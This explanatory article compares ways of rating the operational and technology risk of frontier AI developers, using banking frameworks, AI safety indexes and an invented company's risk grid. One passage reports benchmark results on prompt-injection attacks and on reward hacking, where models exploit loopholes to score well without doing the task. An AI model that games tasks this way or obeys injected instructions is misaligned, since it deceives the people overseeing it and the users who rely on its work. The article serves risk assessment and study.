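# Scoring frameworks for the operational and technology risk of frontier AI developers

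## What a rating of an AI developer's risk measures

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Investors, insurers, customers, regulators and campaigners want to know how much can go wrong at such a company, and a handful of organisations publish relevant ratings. Some ratings are letter grades, some are percentages, and some are simple checklists of good practices.

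Ratings of AI developers differ more in what they measure than in their format. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, reads companies' published safety policies. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, attacks the models themselves and counts how often the attacks work. An insurer wants to know what a bad year would cost. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a grade means little unless the reader knows what the grader looked at.

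### Operational risk and technology risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from banking, where supervisors have long worried about losses unrelated to bad loans or falling markets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, gives the current definition of operational risk in *Operational risk* (2026). Operational risk is the chance that a bank loses money because its own processes, people or systems fall short or break down, or because of external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

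For an AI developer, this covers an outage after a botched software update, an employee who sells trade secrets, a fire at a data centre and the settlement of a lawsuit. It excludes strategic risk, such as a wrong bet on what customers will want to buy, and reputational risk, such as losing subscribers after bad press. Leaving out reputation is awkward when a company's business depends on trust, and the committee itself advises banks to consider strategic and reputational risks "where appropriate".

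Technology risk is the part of operational risk that comes from the failure, misuse or compromise of computer systems, including AI models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also treats information and communication technology risk as a subcategory of operational risk. It counts hardware, software, data and operating environments as technology, which is broad enough to cover a trained model.

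### Hazard, exposure and control

One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove any restrictions the developer built in.

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Here it is, for example, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, once people who would use it that way have the model. Exposure is how much the developer, or others because of the developer, could lose if the hazard causes harm. The developer loses its lead over competitors and some of the return on what it spent on training. Other people bear the losses from every break-in that the stolen model makes possible. A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or size of a loss. Encrypting the weights and limiting how many employees can access them both lower the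 likelihood. Lowering the size is harder because nobody can recall a copied file.

Inherent risk is the risk a developer would face without its controls, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. Suppose that without controls thieves would have a 10% chance each year of getting the developer's model weights, and that a theft would cost it $2 billion. The inherent risk is then an expected loss of $200 million a year. If controls cut the chance to 2%, the residual risk is $40 million a year. A smaller developer with no controls, the same 10% chance of theft and $400 million at stake would also have a residual risk of $40 million a year.

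A lender looking only at expected losses might treat the two companies alike, but a regulator probably shouldn't, because the larger company's figure holds only as long as its controls work and neither figure includes what other people would lose. The Basel Committee asks banks to set thresholds or limits for both inherent and residual risk, presumably because controls can fail.

### Four things a rating can measure

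A rating of an AI developer can measure the quality of the company's written policy, the quality of its practice, the safety of its models, or the loss it may suffer or cause. Readers can easily confuse these scores, and each requires different evidence.

The written policy is usually a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise. The company describes a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches that threshold, the company must have stronger security and misuse safeguards in place. If it can't, it must stop deploying or developing the model.

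METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve safety policies. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and a company first published one that September.

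Publication of safety frameworks was voluntary and patchy until the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a meeting of governments and companies where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. Four more companies signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, and notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

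California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must supply a framework to the EU AI Office.

A written policy is the easiest of the four objects to rate because the evidence is its text, which is public. Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks and deliberately ignored everything else the companies had published. They acknowledge that their criteria cover only whether a commitment is present, so a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

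The score also depends heavily on the criteria. In an early checklist of 42 practices, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence found that no company met more than 82% of them. SaferAI, whose criteria borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave the best framework it scored 34%. The two exercises covered different companies and documents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is unlikely to mean that the industry's policies had become less than half as good.

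A company can also write a good policy and then not follow it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the document in which a developer reports on a model and its tests). Conversely, a company with careful habits but little documentation can get a worse score than it deserves.

Evidence about practice would include test reports, internal records, independent audits, employees' accounts and the way the company handled past incidents. Outsiders see only some of this. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, a panel of seven experts grades nine companies. For the section on risk assessment, the panel is asked to judge the assessments that companies have carried out, not their promises. But companies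 rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the institute cannot assess it. Readers can therefore find out what eleven developers have promised to do about the theft of weights, but very little about their practice.

Evidence about a model's safety comes from testing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Another measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's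 GPT-6.2 Astra.

One Google model had the best result on prompt injection, and another had a very poor result on reward hacking. Combining such results into a single score for Google requires deciding how much weight to give each model and test. The tests also do not measure whether the company secures its model weights or would detect a break-in. The Future of Life Institute, whose index uses several outside benchmarks, advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor.

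To rate the last object, loss, an analyst needs evidence that is more commercial, such as claims, settlements, fines, the length and cost of outages, and the liability terms in customer contracts. Frontier AI developers are young companies with a short record, so the analyst also needs scenarios for events that have never happened.

Insurers who specialise in AI put the potential legal liabilities of the biggest developers at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That range is very rough, and these insurers have policies to sell. Still, the cover on offer is small by comparison. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. Anthropic warns in the registration statement for its planned share sale that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover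 a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

### Who bears the loss

A single event can cause losses for both the developer and outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its release. A suspension like that reduces the developer's sales and leaves businesses that have built products on the model without a supplier. An ordinary outage does the same on a smaller scale.

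In wrongful-death suits, by contrast, the loss falls first on users and their families. Plaintiffs allege that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A company shares that loss only if it settles or a court orders it to pay.

The Basel definition of operational risk includes legal risk, which connects harm to outsiders with the developer's own losses. Better Regulation's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* reprints a footnote to the Basel Committee's capital standard that lists fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements as examples. Harm to outsiders therefore counts as operational risk only to the extent that the developer is made to pay for it. The developer's loss is zero if nobody sues, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to a particular model.

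The loss a developer can bear is also limited. The Hindustan Times observes that a major incident could exceed even a large developer's financial buffers. Victims would bear the rest of the loss, or taxpayers would if the government provided the liability backstop that some industry officials have called for. A rating that strictly followed the banking definition would therefore be least informative about the worst cases, which safety frameworks exist to prevent.

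How much this matters depends on who is using the rating. A lender wants to know whether the developer can repay its debts, so it cares almost entirely about the developer's own losses. A liability insurer has more reason to care about harm to outsiders, because it pays when they win claims against the developer, but only up to the policy limit.

Business customers worry about interruptions and, as Stelling and colleagues point out, about operational and liability risks they might inherit from the developer. Many of them would find a rating of the particular model they use more useful than a rating of the company. In iAfrica's report, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter makes this point about firms that host an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own machines. He says they need to know how the model behaves by default because they can't count on the developer's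 safeguards around it.

Regulators have to consider harm to outsiders even when no one could recover damages for it. They also want to know whether a company is meeting its legal duties, and a close reading of the written framework directly helps them judge that. The public bears any losses that nobody else covers. Campaigners who act in its name tend to use ratings to shame companies that lag behind, or to argue for regulation where companies won't act voluntarily.

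### The published ratings

The main published ratings measure policies, practice or models, and none estimates a loss in money. They go out of date quickly because all three keep changing. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, so an older score may reflect a promise that a company no longer makes.

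The institute's survey of related work also gives the latest dates for SaferAI's ratings and for AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks.

| Who makes it | What it rates | Form | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (*AI Safety Index*) | Mainly company practice, with separate grades for written frameworks and for current harms, which include model test results | Panel grade, from A+ to F | July 2026 |
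| SaferAI | Written safety frameworks | Weighted index, in percent | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Company practice on catastrophic risks | Index, in percent | 15 September 2025 |
| Gray Swan (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*) | Models | Benchmark results for each model | 2026 |

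## Dividing a developer's exposure into elements and dimensions

Most frameworks divide a company into parts and score each part, because a single score for the whole company's operational risk would mostly record the assessor's impression, and nobody else could check which facts went into it. They then combine the scores or report them separately.

A developer's exposure can be laid out as a grid. Each row is an element, a part of the developer that can suffer or cause a loss, and each column is a dimension, a property on which the assessor scores every element. Each cell holds the score for one element on one dimension, such as the strength of the controls around the model weights.

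### A grid for an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented company, sells $3 billion a year of access to its model, through a chat service and through an interface that other companies build on. It rents its computers from one cloud provider. Two outside firms test its models before release. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, write much of its code.

Larkfield's grid has six rows and four columns, and every score runs from 1 to 5. For size of loss, 1 means less than $1 million and each further step multiplies the amount by ten, so 5 means $1 billion or more. For likelihood, 1 means less than once a century, 3 means about once in ten years and 5 means more than once a year. In the columns for controls and evidence, 5 is the best score.

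| Element | Size of loss | Likelihood | Strength of controls | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training and research computers | | | | |
| Public service | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AI agents used inside the company | | | | |
| Staff and decision-making | | | | |
| Suppliers and test contractors | | | | |

Larkfield stands to lose $2 billion if thieves copy its weights, mainly because competitors could catch up without paying for the training, so the size of loss scores 5. Without controls, the assessor expects a theft about once in ten years, so likelihood scores 3. Larkfield encrypts the weights and lets only forty employees read them, but it also gives one of its test contractors a full copy, so the controls score 3. The evidence scores 2 because everything the assessor knows about this comes from a four-page security summary that Larkfield wrote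 itself.

Larkfield takes in about $8 million a day, and a two-day outage of its public service would cost it perhaps $20 million, including refunds to business customers, which scores a 3. Larkfield updates its software every week and any update could break the service, so the likelihood without controls is a 5. It tries each update on 1% of users first and can reverse it within minutes. These controls would earn full marks if the whole service didn't depend on one cloud provider. The evidence is good because customers notice outages and keep their own logs, though only Larkfield can explain what caused an outage.

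The likelihood column has to show likelihood before controls. If the assessor lowered it because of the encryption and then credited the encryption in the next column, the same control would count twice. The size of loss column covers only Larkfield's own losses, so a regulator would want another column for losses to other people.

Adding up the four scores in a row would be meaningless, since a high number is bad in two columns and good in the other two. The scores are more useful kept separate. For the model weights, the assessor first needs better evidence, because a 3 for controls that rests on the company's own summary could easily be a 1 or a 4. For the public service, the assessor should ask what Larkfield would do if its cloud provider failed.

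The grid could have other columns. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, sorted 16 frameworks for assessing AI systems by whether they covered hazard, exposure, vulnerability and mitigation risk. Few covered mitigation risk, the risk that countermeasures themselves create. Larkfield's grid also omits it. If the company routed all access to the weights through one monitoring program, an attacker who broke into that program could reach all the weights, and the grid would have no column for that risk.

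### Testing the division

A good division covers everything that can go wrong, has no overlapping parts, and has cells an assessor can score from evidence. Larkfield's grid only partly meets each of these criteria.

An assessor can test the grid's coverage by thinking of possible losses and checking whether each has a row. If a group of authors sued Larkfield over books in its training data, the lawsuit would have no obvious place because training data isn't an element in the grid. The assessor could add a row, or could put the claim under staff and decision-making because people chose the data. Either choice works if the assessor writes the rule down and applies it to every company.

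Overlap is harder to remove. The weights sit on Larkfield's research computers, and copies run the public service. If someone breaks into the research computers and steals the weights, the loss could go in the row for the computers or the row for the weights. One rule is to record a loss under the element that suffers it, here the weights. But suppliers and contractors mostly cause losses to other elements, so their row would be nearly empty under this rule. The assessor can keep that row to look for weak controls, as long as nobody adds its losses to those in the other rows.

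The evidence test catches cells that sound reasonable but can't be scored from evidence. For example, if the assessor can't name any fact that would move the likelihood of a bad decision by Larkfield's board from 2 to 3, the score in that cell is a guess. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026), a proposal for rating software companies, calls for marking an assessment as provisional, or suspending it until more evidence turns up, rather than giving a middling score when evidence is missing. That seems right, since someone reading a table can't tell a 3 that means "average" from a 3 that means "no idea".

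### Cause, event and consequence

Much of the overlap comes from mixing up why something went wrong, what happened and what it cost.

Suppose an employee of Larkfield's test contractor copies the model weights onto a drive and takes it home. The Basel Committee's definition of operational risk refers to processes, people, systems and external events. The theft fits "people" because a person did it, and "systems" because Larkfield's access system let a tester download a complete copy. It also looks like an external event, because the tester works for another company. One could also argue for "processes" if nobody at Larkfield ever asked how the contractor vets its staff.

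Each of these answers is correct, because the list contains causes and a theft can have several. The theft was still one event, the unauthorised copying of the weights. Its consequences include the cost of an investigation, the lost lead over competitors, claims from customers, and whatever harm people do with the copy. A framework with separate rows for "insider threats", "data theft" and "loss of competitive position" mixes a cause, an event and a consequence, so this theft would belong in all three.

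The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, its standard for the capital banks must hold against operational risk, classifies losses by type of event. It lists seven types, each divided into narrower categories with examples. Banks must also record the causes of losses, but as separate descriptive information.

| Event type | What it covers | A case at Larkfield |
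|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking that involves an insider | An engineer sells training methods to a competitor |
| External fraud | Fraud, theft or hacking by a third party | Hackers steal customers' conversations |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, and discrimination | A dismissed researcher wins compensation |
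| Clients, products and business practices | Negligent or unintentional failures towards clients, and flaws in a product | A clinic sues after the model gives it a wrong dose |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism and vandalism | A flood wrecks the offices |
| Business disruption and system failures | Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | The public service goes down for two days |
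| Execution, delivery and process management | Processing mistakes, missed obligations and disputes with suppliers | Larkfield pays a fine for a late incident report |

The contractor's employee is still a little hard to classify. Internal fraud requires at least one "internal party", while external fraud is the act of a "third party". External fraud is the more natural reading, since the tester works for someone else and the examples under that heading include theft of information. But a tester who has had a Larkfield badge and account for two years might well count as internal. The committee requires banks to document their criteria for allocating losses. For a rating, putting the same theft under the same type at every company matters more than which type the assessor picks.

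European regulators have gone further in separating events from causes. The European Banking Authority (EBA) published a draft standard, *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025), whose event types and narrower categories are mutually exclusive and together cover all operational risk losses. A bank can then attach several attributes to the same loss. ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data, says in *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* that an attribute can record a cause or characteristic whatever the event type. The final list of attributes includes one for cyber risk.

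Under this scheme, Larkfield would file the theft once, as external fraud, and attach the cyber attribute. It could also add its own label for contractors. Any total would include the loss only once, and someone looking for losses involving contractors could still find it.

The Basel standard also requires a bank to group separate losses into one event if they share a root cause. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives the example of a data breach after which a bank has to reimburse many customers for fraud. Larkfield would likewise count the investigators' bill and any later settlements as part of the one theft.

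Banks also record when an event happened, when they discovered it and when the loss reached their accounts. For a copied file, these dates could be far apart. The tester might copy the weights in March, Larkfield might notice in November, and its lawyers might set money aside the following year. A rating made in June, between the copying and its discovery, would not have reflected the event.

The seven types need some adapting to suit an AI developer. A flawed product is one of many sources of loss for a bank, but Larkfield's product is the model itself, so dangerous advice, faulty code and many other harms from the model's behaviour would fall under "clients, products and business practices". Basel lists "model errors" under that type but "model / system misoperation" under execution, delivery and process management, so it isn't obvious where a chatbot's mistake should go.

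Loss records also omit dangers that haven't yet caused a financial loss. The standard's usual threshold for recording an event is €20,000, so if someone steals the weights and never uses them, the theft might appear only through the cost of the investigation. A list of event types also has no scores for likelihood or controls, so it can't supply the grid's columns on its own.

### How bank examiners rate technology

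US bank regulators have a rating that comes closer to a grade for technology risk, the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT). The Federal Reserve's *Information Technology* explains that URSIT applies to both banks and the technology companies that serve them. This makes it a closer precedent for an AI developer than most banking rules.

URSIT divides a company by function. The Michigan Office of Credit Unions' *URSIT Ratings* (2018), a state regulator's manual for examiners, lists four components: audit, management, development and acquisition, and support and delivery. Examiners rate each component from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), then give the company a composite rating on a similar scale. The composite rating determines how much attention the company gets from supervisors.

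Examiners set the composite by judgement, and the manual says it is not an arithmetic average. Suppose Larkfield gets 1 for audit, 2 for management, 1 for development and acquisition, and 4 for support and delivery (the day-to-day running of its systems). The average is 2, which for a composite means safe and sound performance with modest weaknesses. But a component rating of 4 means an unsafe and unsound environment that may threaten the company's future. An examiner could reasonably give a composite of 3 or 4, because the manual allows one poor component to weigh heavily and gives more weight to risks that threaten the company or its customers.

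However, nobody can recalculate a composite that rests on judgement. Two examiners with the same four component ratings might give different composites, and a reader would have to check their written reasons to find out why.

The components overlap as well. If Larkfield's auditors find a security hole and nobody fixes it, the failure counts against both audit, which covers follow-up on known weaknesses, and management, which covers the timeliness of corrective action.

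CAMELS, the broader rating of a bank's overall condition, has a similar problem. FFIEC (2026), the council through which US regulators coordinate bank examinations, proposed revisions to it in May. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some respondents warned the revised management component would still risk double counting. Others wanted technology to be a prominent component of its own. That would make technology failures easier to see, but a bad IT project is usually a management failure too, so it could count under both components.

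URSIT does not report exposure separately. Its composite rating reflects how well a company manages its risk much more than how much risk it has. To get a composite of 1, a company needs risk management that suits its size, complexity and risk profile, so a small lender with simple systems and a huge payment processor can both earn a 1, even though a failure at the processor would do far more damage.

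The council's Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, which it released in 2015 for banks to fill in themselves, scored a bank's inherent risk separately from the maturity of its security. It rated inherent risk in five categories, including the technologies a bank used and the threats it faced, on five levels from "least" to "most". It rated maturity in five domains, from "baseline" to "innovative". The bank then compared the results. Baseline security might be enough for a bank with minimal inherent risk, but it would indicate a gap at a bank with significant inherent risk.

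The council retired the tool on 31 August 2025 because newer government and industry resources had appeared, and it directed banks to those. The retirement is therefore not evidence against scoring inherent risk and controls separately.

### An early attempt for AI projects

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists the qualities that a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. AGI is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Unlike bank examiners, who can assume that a company means to run its systems safely and ask how well it does so, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not assume this of AI developers. The document dates from November 2017, and the institute released it with only light editing after several failed attempts at a version its staff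 were happy with.

The six dimensions are:

- **trustworthy command**, meaning that the people with legal and practical control over the AI understand the danger and won't override its safeguards
- **research closure**, the ability to keep discoveries inside the project
- **strong operational security**, which protects code and ideas from thieves, including foreign intelligence agencies
- **common good commitment**, a credible intention to use the AI for everyone's benefit
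- **alignment mindset**, a deep understanding of how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend
- **requisite resource levels**, enough money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less careful competitors

Each dimension has levels called token, improving and adequate, and some also have an excellent level. For security, a project is at the token level if random people can't wander through its building. At the improving level, "your little brother cannot steal the IP" (the project's code and ideas), because the project uses encryption and its members sign confidentiality agreements. At the adequate level, a major government would need to make an unusual effort to steal the project's work unnoticed. This requires screening members as if for a government security clearance and keeping servers in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks. Larkfield,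 which keeps its encrypted weights on rented cloud computers, would be at the improving level.

Yudkowsky says that he tends to see only "adequate" and "not adequate", and he supplied finer levels because the researcher he was writing for asked for them. When two projects join, he gives the combined project the lower of their levels, because careful screening at one doesn't help if the other has brought unscreened people into the building. By the same reasoning, if Larkfield's contractor holds a full copy of the weights, Larkfield's security would be no better than the contractor's.

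His thresholds assume a period of at least a year in which a project could build an AGI but could not yet make it safe enough to use, while anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. On that assumption, it makes sense to demand near-total secrecy and protection against governments. A reader who finds the scenario unlikely has much less reason to accept the thresholds or to treat secrecy as a virtue. Secrecy also makes any project harder to rate, because outsiders have little evidence to score.

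The document is an incomplete way to divide a developer's exposure. It has no scores for the size or likelihood of a loss, or for the quality of the evidence, and it doesn't cover outages, lawsuits or customers. It also treats the project as a single unit, which would be one row with six columns in the grid.

Alignment mindset also fails the evidence test. Yudkowsky thought a project could realistically get it only by trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, or possibly Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He admits that there are no clear instructions for improving on it that don't depend on particular people, so an insurer could hardly use it. Still, the list covers whether the people in charge would stop if they had to, which ordinary operational risk frameworks tend to miss.

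### Separate scales and no overall grade

Mandl and colleagues ask a more commercial question about how well a software company would cope if AI changed its market. They use "exposure" more narrowly, to mean the pressure that AI puts on a company's business model. A translation company whose customers could use a chatbot instead has high exposure. Resilience is a company's capacity to absorb that pressure and adapt. They score exposure and resilience from 1 to 5 and deliberately do not combine the two scores.

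The exposure score starts from the worse of two ratings: how easily AI could replace what customers pay for, and how easily someone could rebuild the product. It gains a point if pressure from competitors or customers reaches 4, gains another if AI weakens the business model, and loses one if AI strengthens it. The resilience score starts from the weaker of the company's protected market position and its adaptability. It gains a point if technical maturity and the ability to carry out projects are both at least 4, and loses one if the economics of the company's AI work are poor.

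In the proposal's worked example, an invented company scores 4 on replacement and 3 on rebuilding. Strong competition and a business model that AI weakens each add a point, so its exposure comes to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which the rules cap at 5. For resilience, the company scores 4 on market position and 3 on adaptability, gains a point for technical strength, and ends with a 4.

A single grade would have hidden that this company is both under severe pressure and well prepared for it. A company under little pressure and with little ability to respond could have received much the same grade. But the proposal sorts companies into four named groups, from "AI-Ready Compounder" to "Acute Threat", and hurried readers will probably treat the names as grades. A move from 3 to 4 on one scale is enough to change a company's group, so Mandl and colleagues suggest flagging scores of 3.

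The most useful part for a developer's grid is the separate score for evidence. The assessor checks whether the evidence is direct, current, complete and independent, and whether different sources agree. Each property gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the default evidence score is the plain average.

Larkfield's security summary would average 0.4, which the proposal classes as low confidence. The summary is current (1), but it covers the protection of the weights only in general terms (0.5) and mentions the contractor's copy without saying how the contractor protects it (0.5). It comes from the company itself (0), and there is no other source for it to agree with (0). If several people had scored the controls independently, the confidence would be the lower of this average and a measure of their agreement, so agreement among assessors who all trusted the same weak summary would not raise it.

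Nobody has yet validated the proposal against what later happened to real companies, as Mandl and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the rules for taking the worst or weakest score as conceptual choices. A grid for scoring AI developers could borrow the structure but would need its own criteria, because pressure on a business model has little to do with the theft of model weights.

### How finely to divide

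Larkfield's grid has 24 cells. If the assessor split every row into five, there would be 120.

The finer grid would locate problems better. If the cloud provider has excellent controls and the test contractor has almost none, a 3 for "suppliers and test contractors" would describe neither, and Larkfield wouldn't know which contract to fix. Mandl and colleagues make the same point about combining too much, but they also warn that too many indicators take more effort and are more likely to overlap. The assessor would have to check 435 pairs for overlap with thirty rows, compared with 15 pairs with six rows.

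Adding cells doesn't add evidence, either. An outsider who splits the weights row into five still has only Larkfield's four-page summary. All five scores for controls would come from the same few paragraphs and would rise and fall together, so the grid would look more detailed without containing more information. Loss records are similarly limited. If Larkfield has a dozen losses a year, the seven Basel types would each have one or two on average, and most cells in a 120-cell grid would be empty.

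The Basel framework nests fine categories inside coarse ones, so that supervisors can compare banks on seven broad types while each bank uses the finer categories to find its own problems. The published ratings of AI developers also use broad categories at the top level. SaferAI has four groups of criteria, and the Future of Life Institute has six domains.

A row is worth splitting when its parts would probably get different scores and the assessor has the evidence to tell them apart. Larkfield's weights row meets the first condition, because the contractor's copy is almost certainly less secure than the copies Larkfield keeps. To meet the second, the assessor would need to see the contract, the access logs and the contractor's rules for vetting its staff.

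## Checklists, maturity levels and minimum requirements

If Larkfield hands over the contract, the access logs and the contractor's vetting rules, the assessor still has to turn them into a score. There are three common ways to do this.

On a checklist, every item is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company limits who can read its model weights, and the result is usually the number of yeses. On a maturity scale, the assessor judges how well the company does something, for example from 1 for improvised, occasional efforts to 5 for a routine that trained staff follow and keep improving. A ladder also uses yes-or-no items but groups them into levels. A company reaches a level only if it meets every item at that level and every level below.

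The 1 to 5 score for strength of controls in Larkfield's grid is a crude maturity scale, because the grid doesn't define what a 3 means.

### Counting disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a checklist that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on, such as the one behind a chatbot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, from December 2025, which has 100 indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, so all indicators have equal weight.

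In 2025 seven companies wrote reports on their own disclosures, and the team compiled reports for six others from public documents. Two team members then independently scored each company on every indicator and discussed any disagreements. Companies could reply to their draft scores, and they clarified or corrected an average of about 19 indicators each. These replies raised the average score by almost 10 points.

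The companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell by 17 points from the previous year. Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The team also made the test harder. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from companies becoming more secretive.

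Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts in.

The index measures openness rather than risk. Its one indicator on the theft of model weights covers whether the developer discloses its security measures, so a company that clearly describes weak measures can score higher on it than one that keeps excellent measures secret. A developer can also get a point without having the information requested. Larkfield rents its computers, so it could satisfy the indicator on energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the cloud provider that does.

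### Grading how well a company does something

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a maturity scale for companies that build or manage AI systems, based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics. A typical statement is "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". Evaluators can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they skip anything that doesn't apply yet, such as monitoring an unreleased system.

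Each score from 1 to 5 rests on three judgements. Coverage is how much of the relevant NIST guidance the company follows. Robustness is whether the work is regular, systematic, properly staffed and funded, able to adapt, and connected to the rest of the business. Input diversity is whether a wide range of people inside and outside the company contribute to decisions. The evaluator rates each as low, medium or high, worth 1, 2 or 3 points. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1, 4 or 5 points gives 2, 6 or 7 gives 3, 8 gives 4, and 9 gives 5.

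Suppose Larkfield tests its model thoroughly for security flaws but barely looks at bias, so its coverage of the topic "measuring risk" is medium. Trained staff run the tests every week, so robustness is high. Only Larkfield's own engineers have any input, so diversity is low. The total is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and the score is 3. A company that covered every risk and consulted widely, but tested only irregularly, would have 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 and would also score 3.

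The two companies have quite different problems, which is why Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to write down their evidence and reasons. Average scores for the four parts of the NIST guide (map, measure, manage and govern) can also help locate a weakness. If a company does well on "govern" and badly on the rest, it may have policies that nobody carries out.

They warn against treating the questionnaire as a checklist, since a company could use it to give false assurance that it complies with the guidance. They also expect evaluators to differ widely, and regard some subjectivity as unavoidable and even useful. A lender comparing two developers would therefore need the same evaluator for both, or at least each evaluator's written reasons.

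*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frontier developers' written safety policies from A to F on each of seven criteria, with the help of 21 more specific indicators. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work.

| Category | Criterion | What graders judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it |
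| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for new dangers and for safeguards that fail |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Whether the company can realistically do what it promises |
| Adherence | Compliance | Whether staff are likely to do it |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether those staff have enough resources and independence |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether the commitments are clear, complete and explained |
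| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether outsiders review the framework and audit its use |

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade a framework. The first is a survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts grade the framework, read each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them at a workshop and can then change their grades. The discussion may bring out better arguments, but participants may also move towards the opinion of the most prominent person in the room. The third is an audit, in which the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. An audit costs more and works only if the company cooperates.

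Grades for compliance and empowerment would probably mean little without an audit. A developer can state in a published policy that its safety team is independent of the product team, but an outsider can't tell from the policy whether the product team overrules the safety team in practice.

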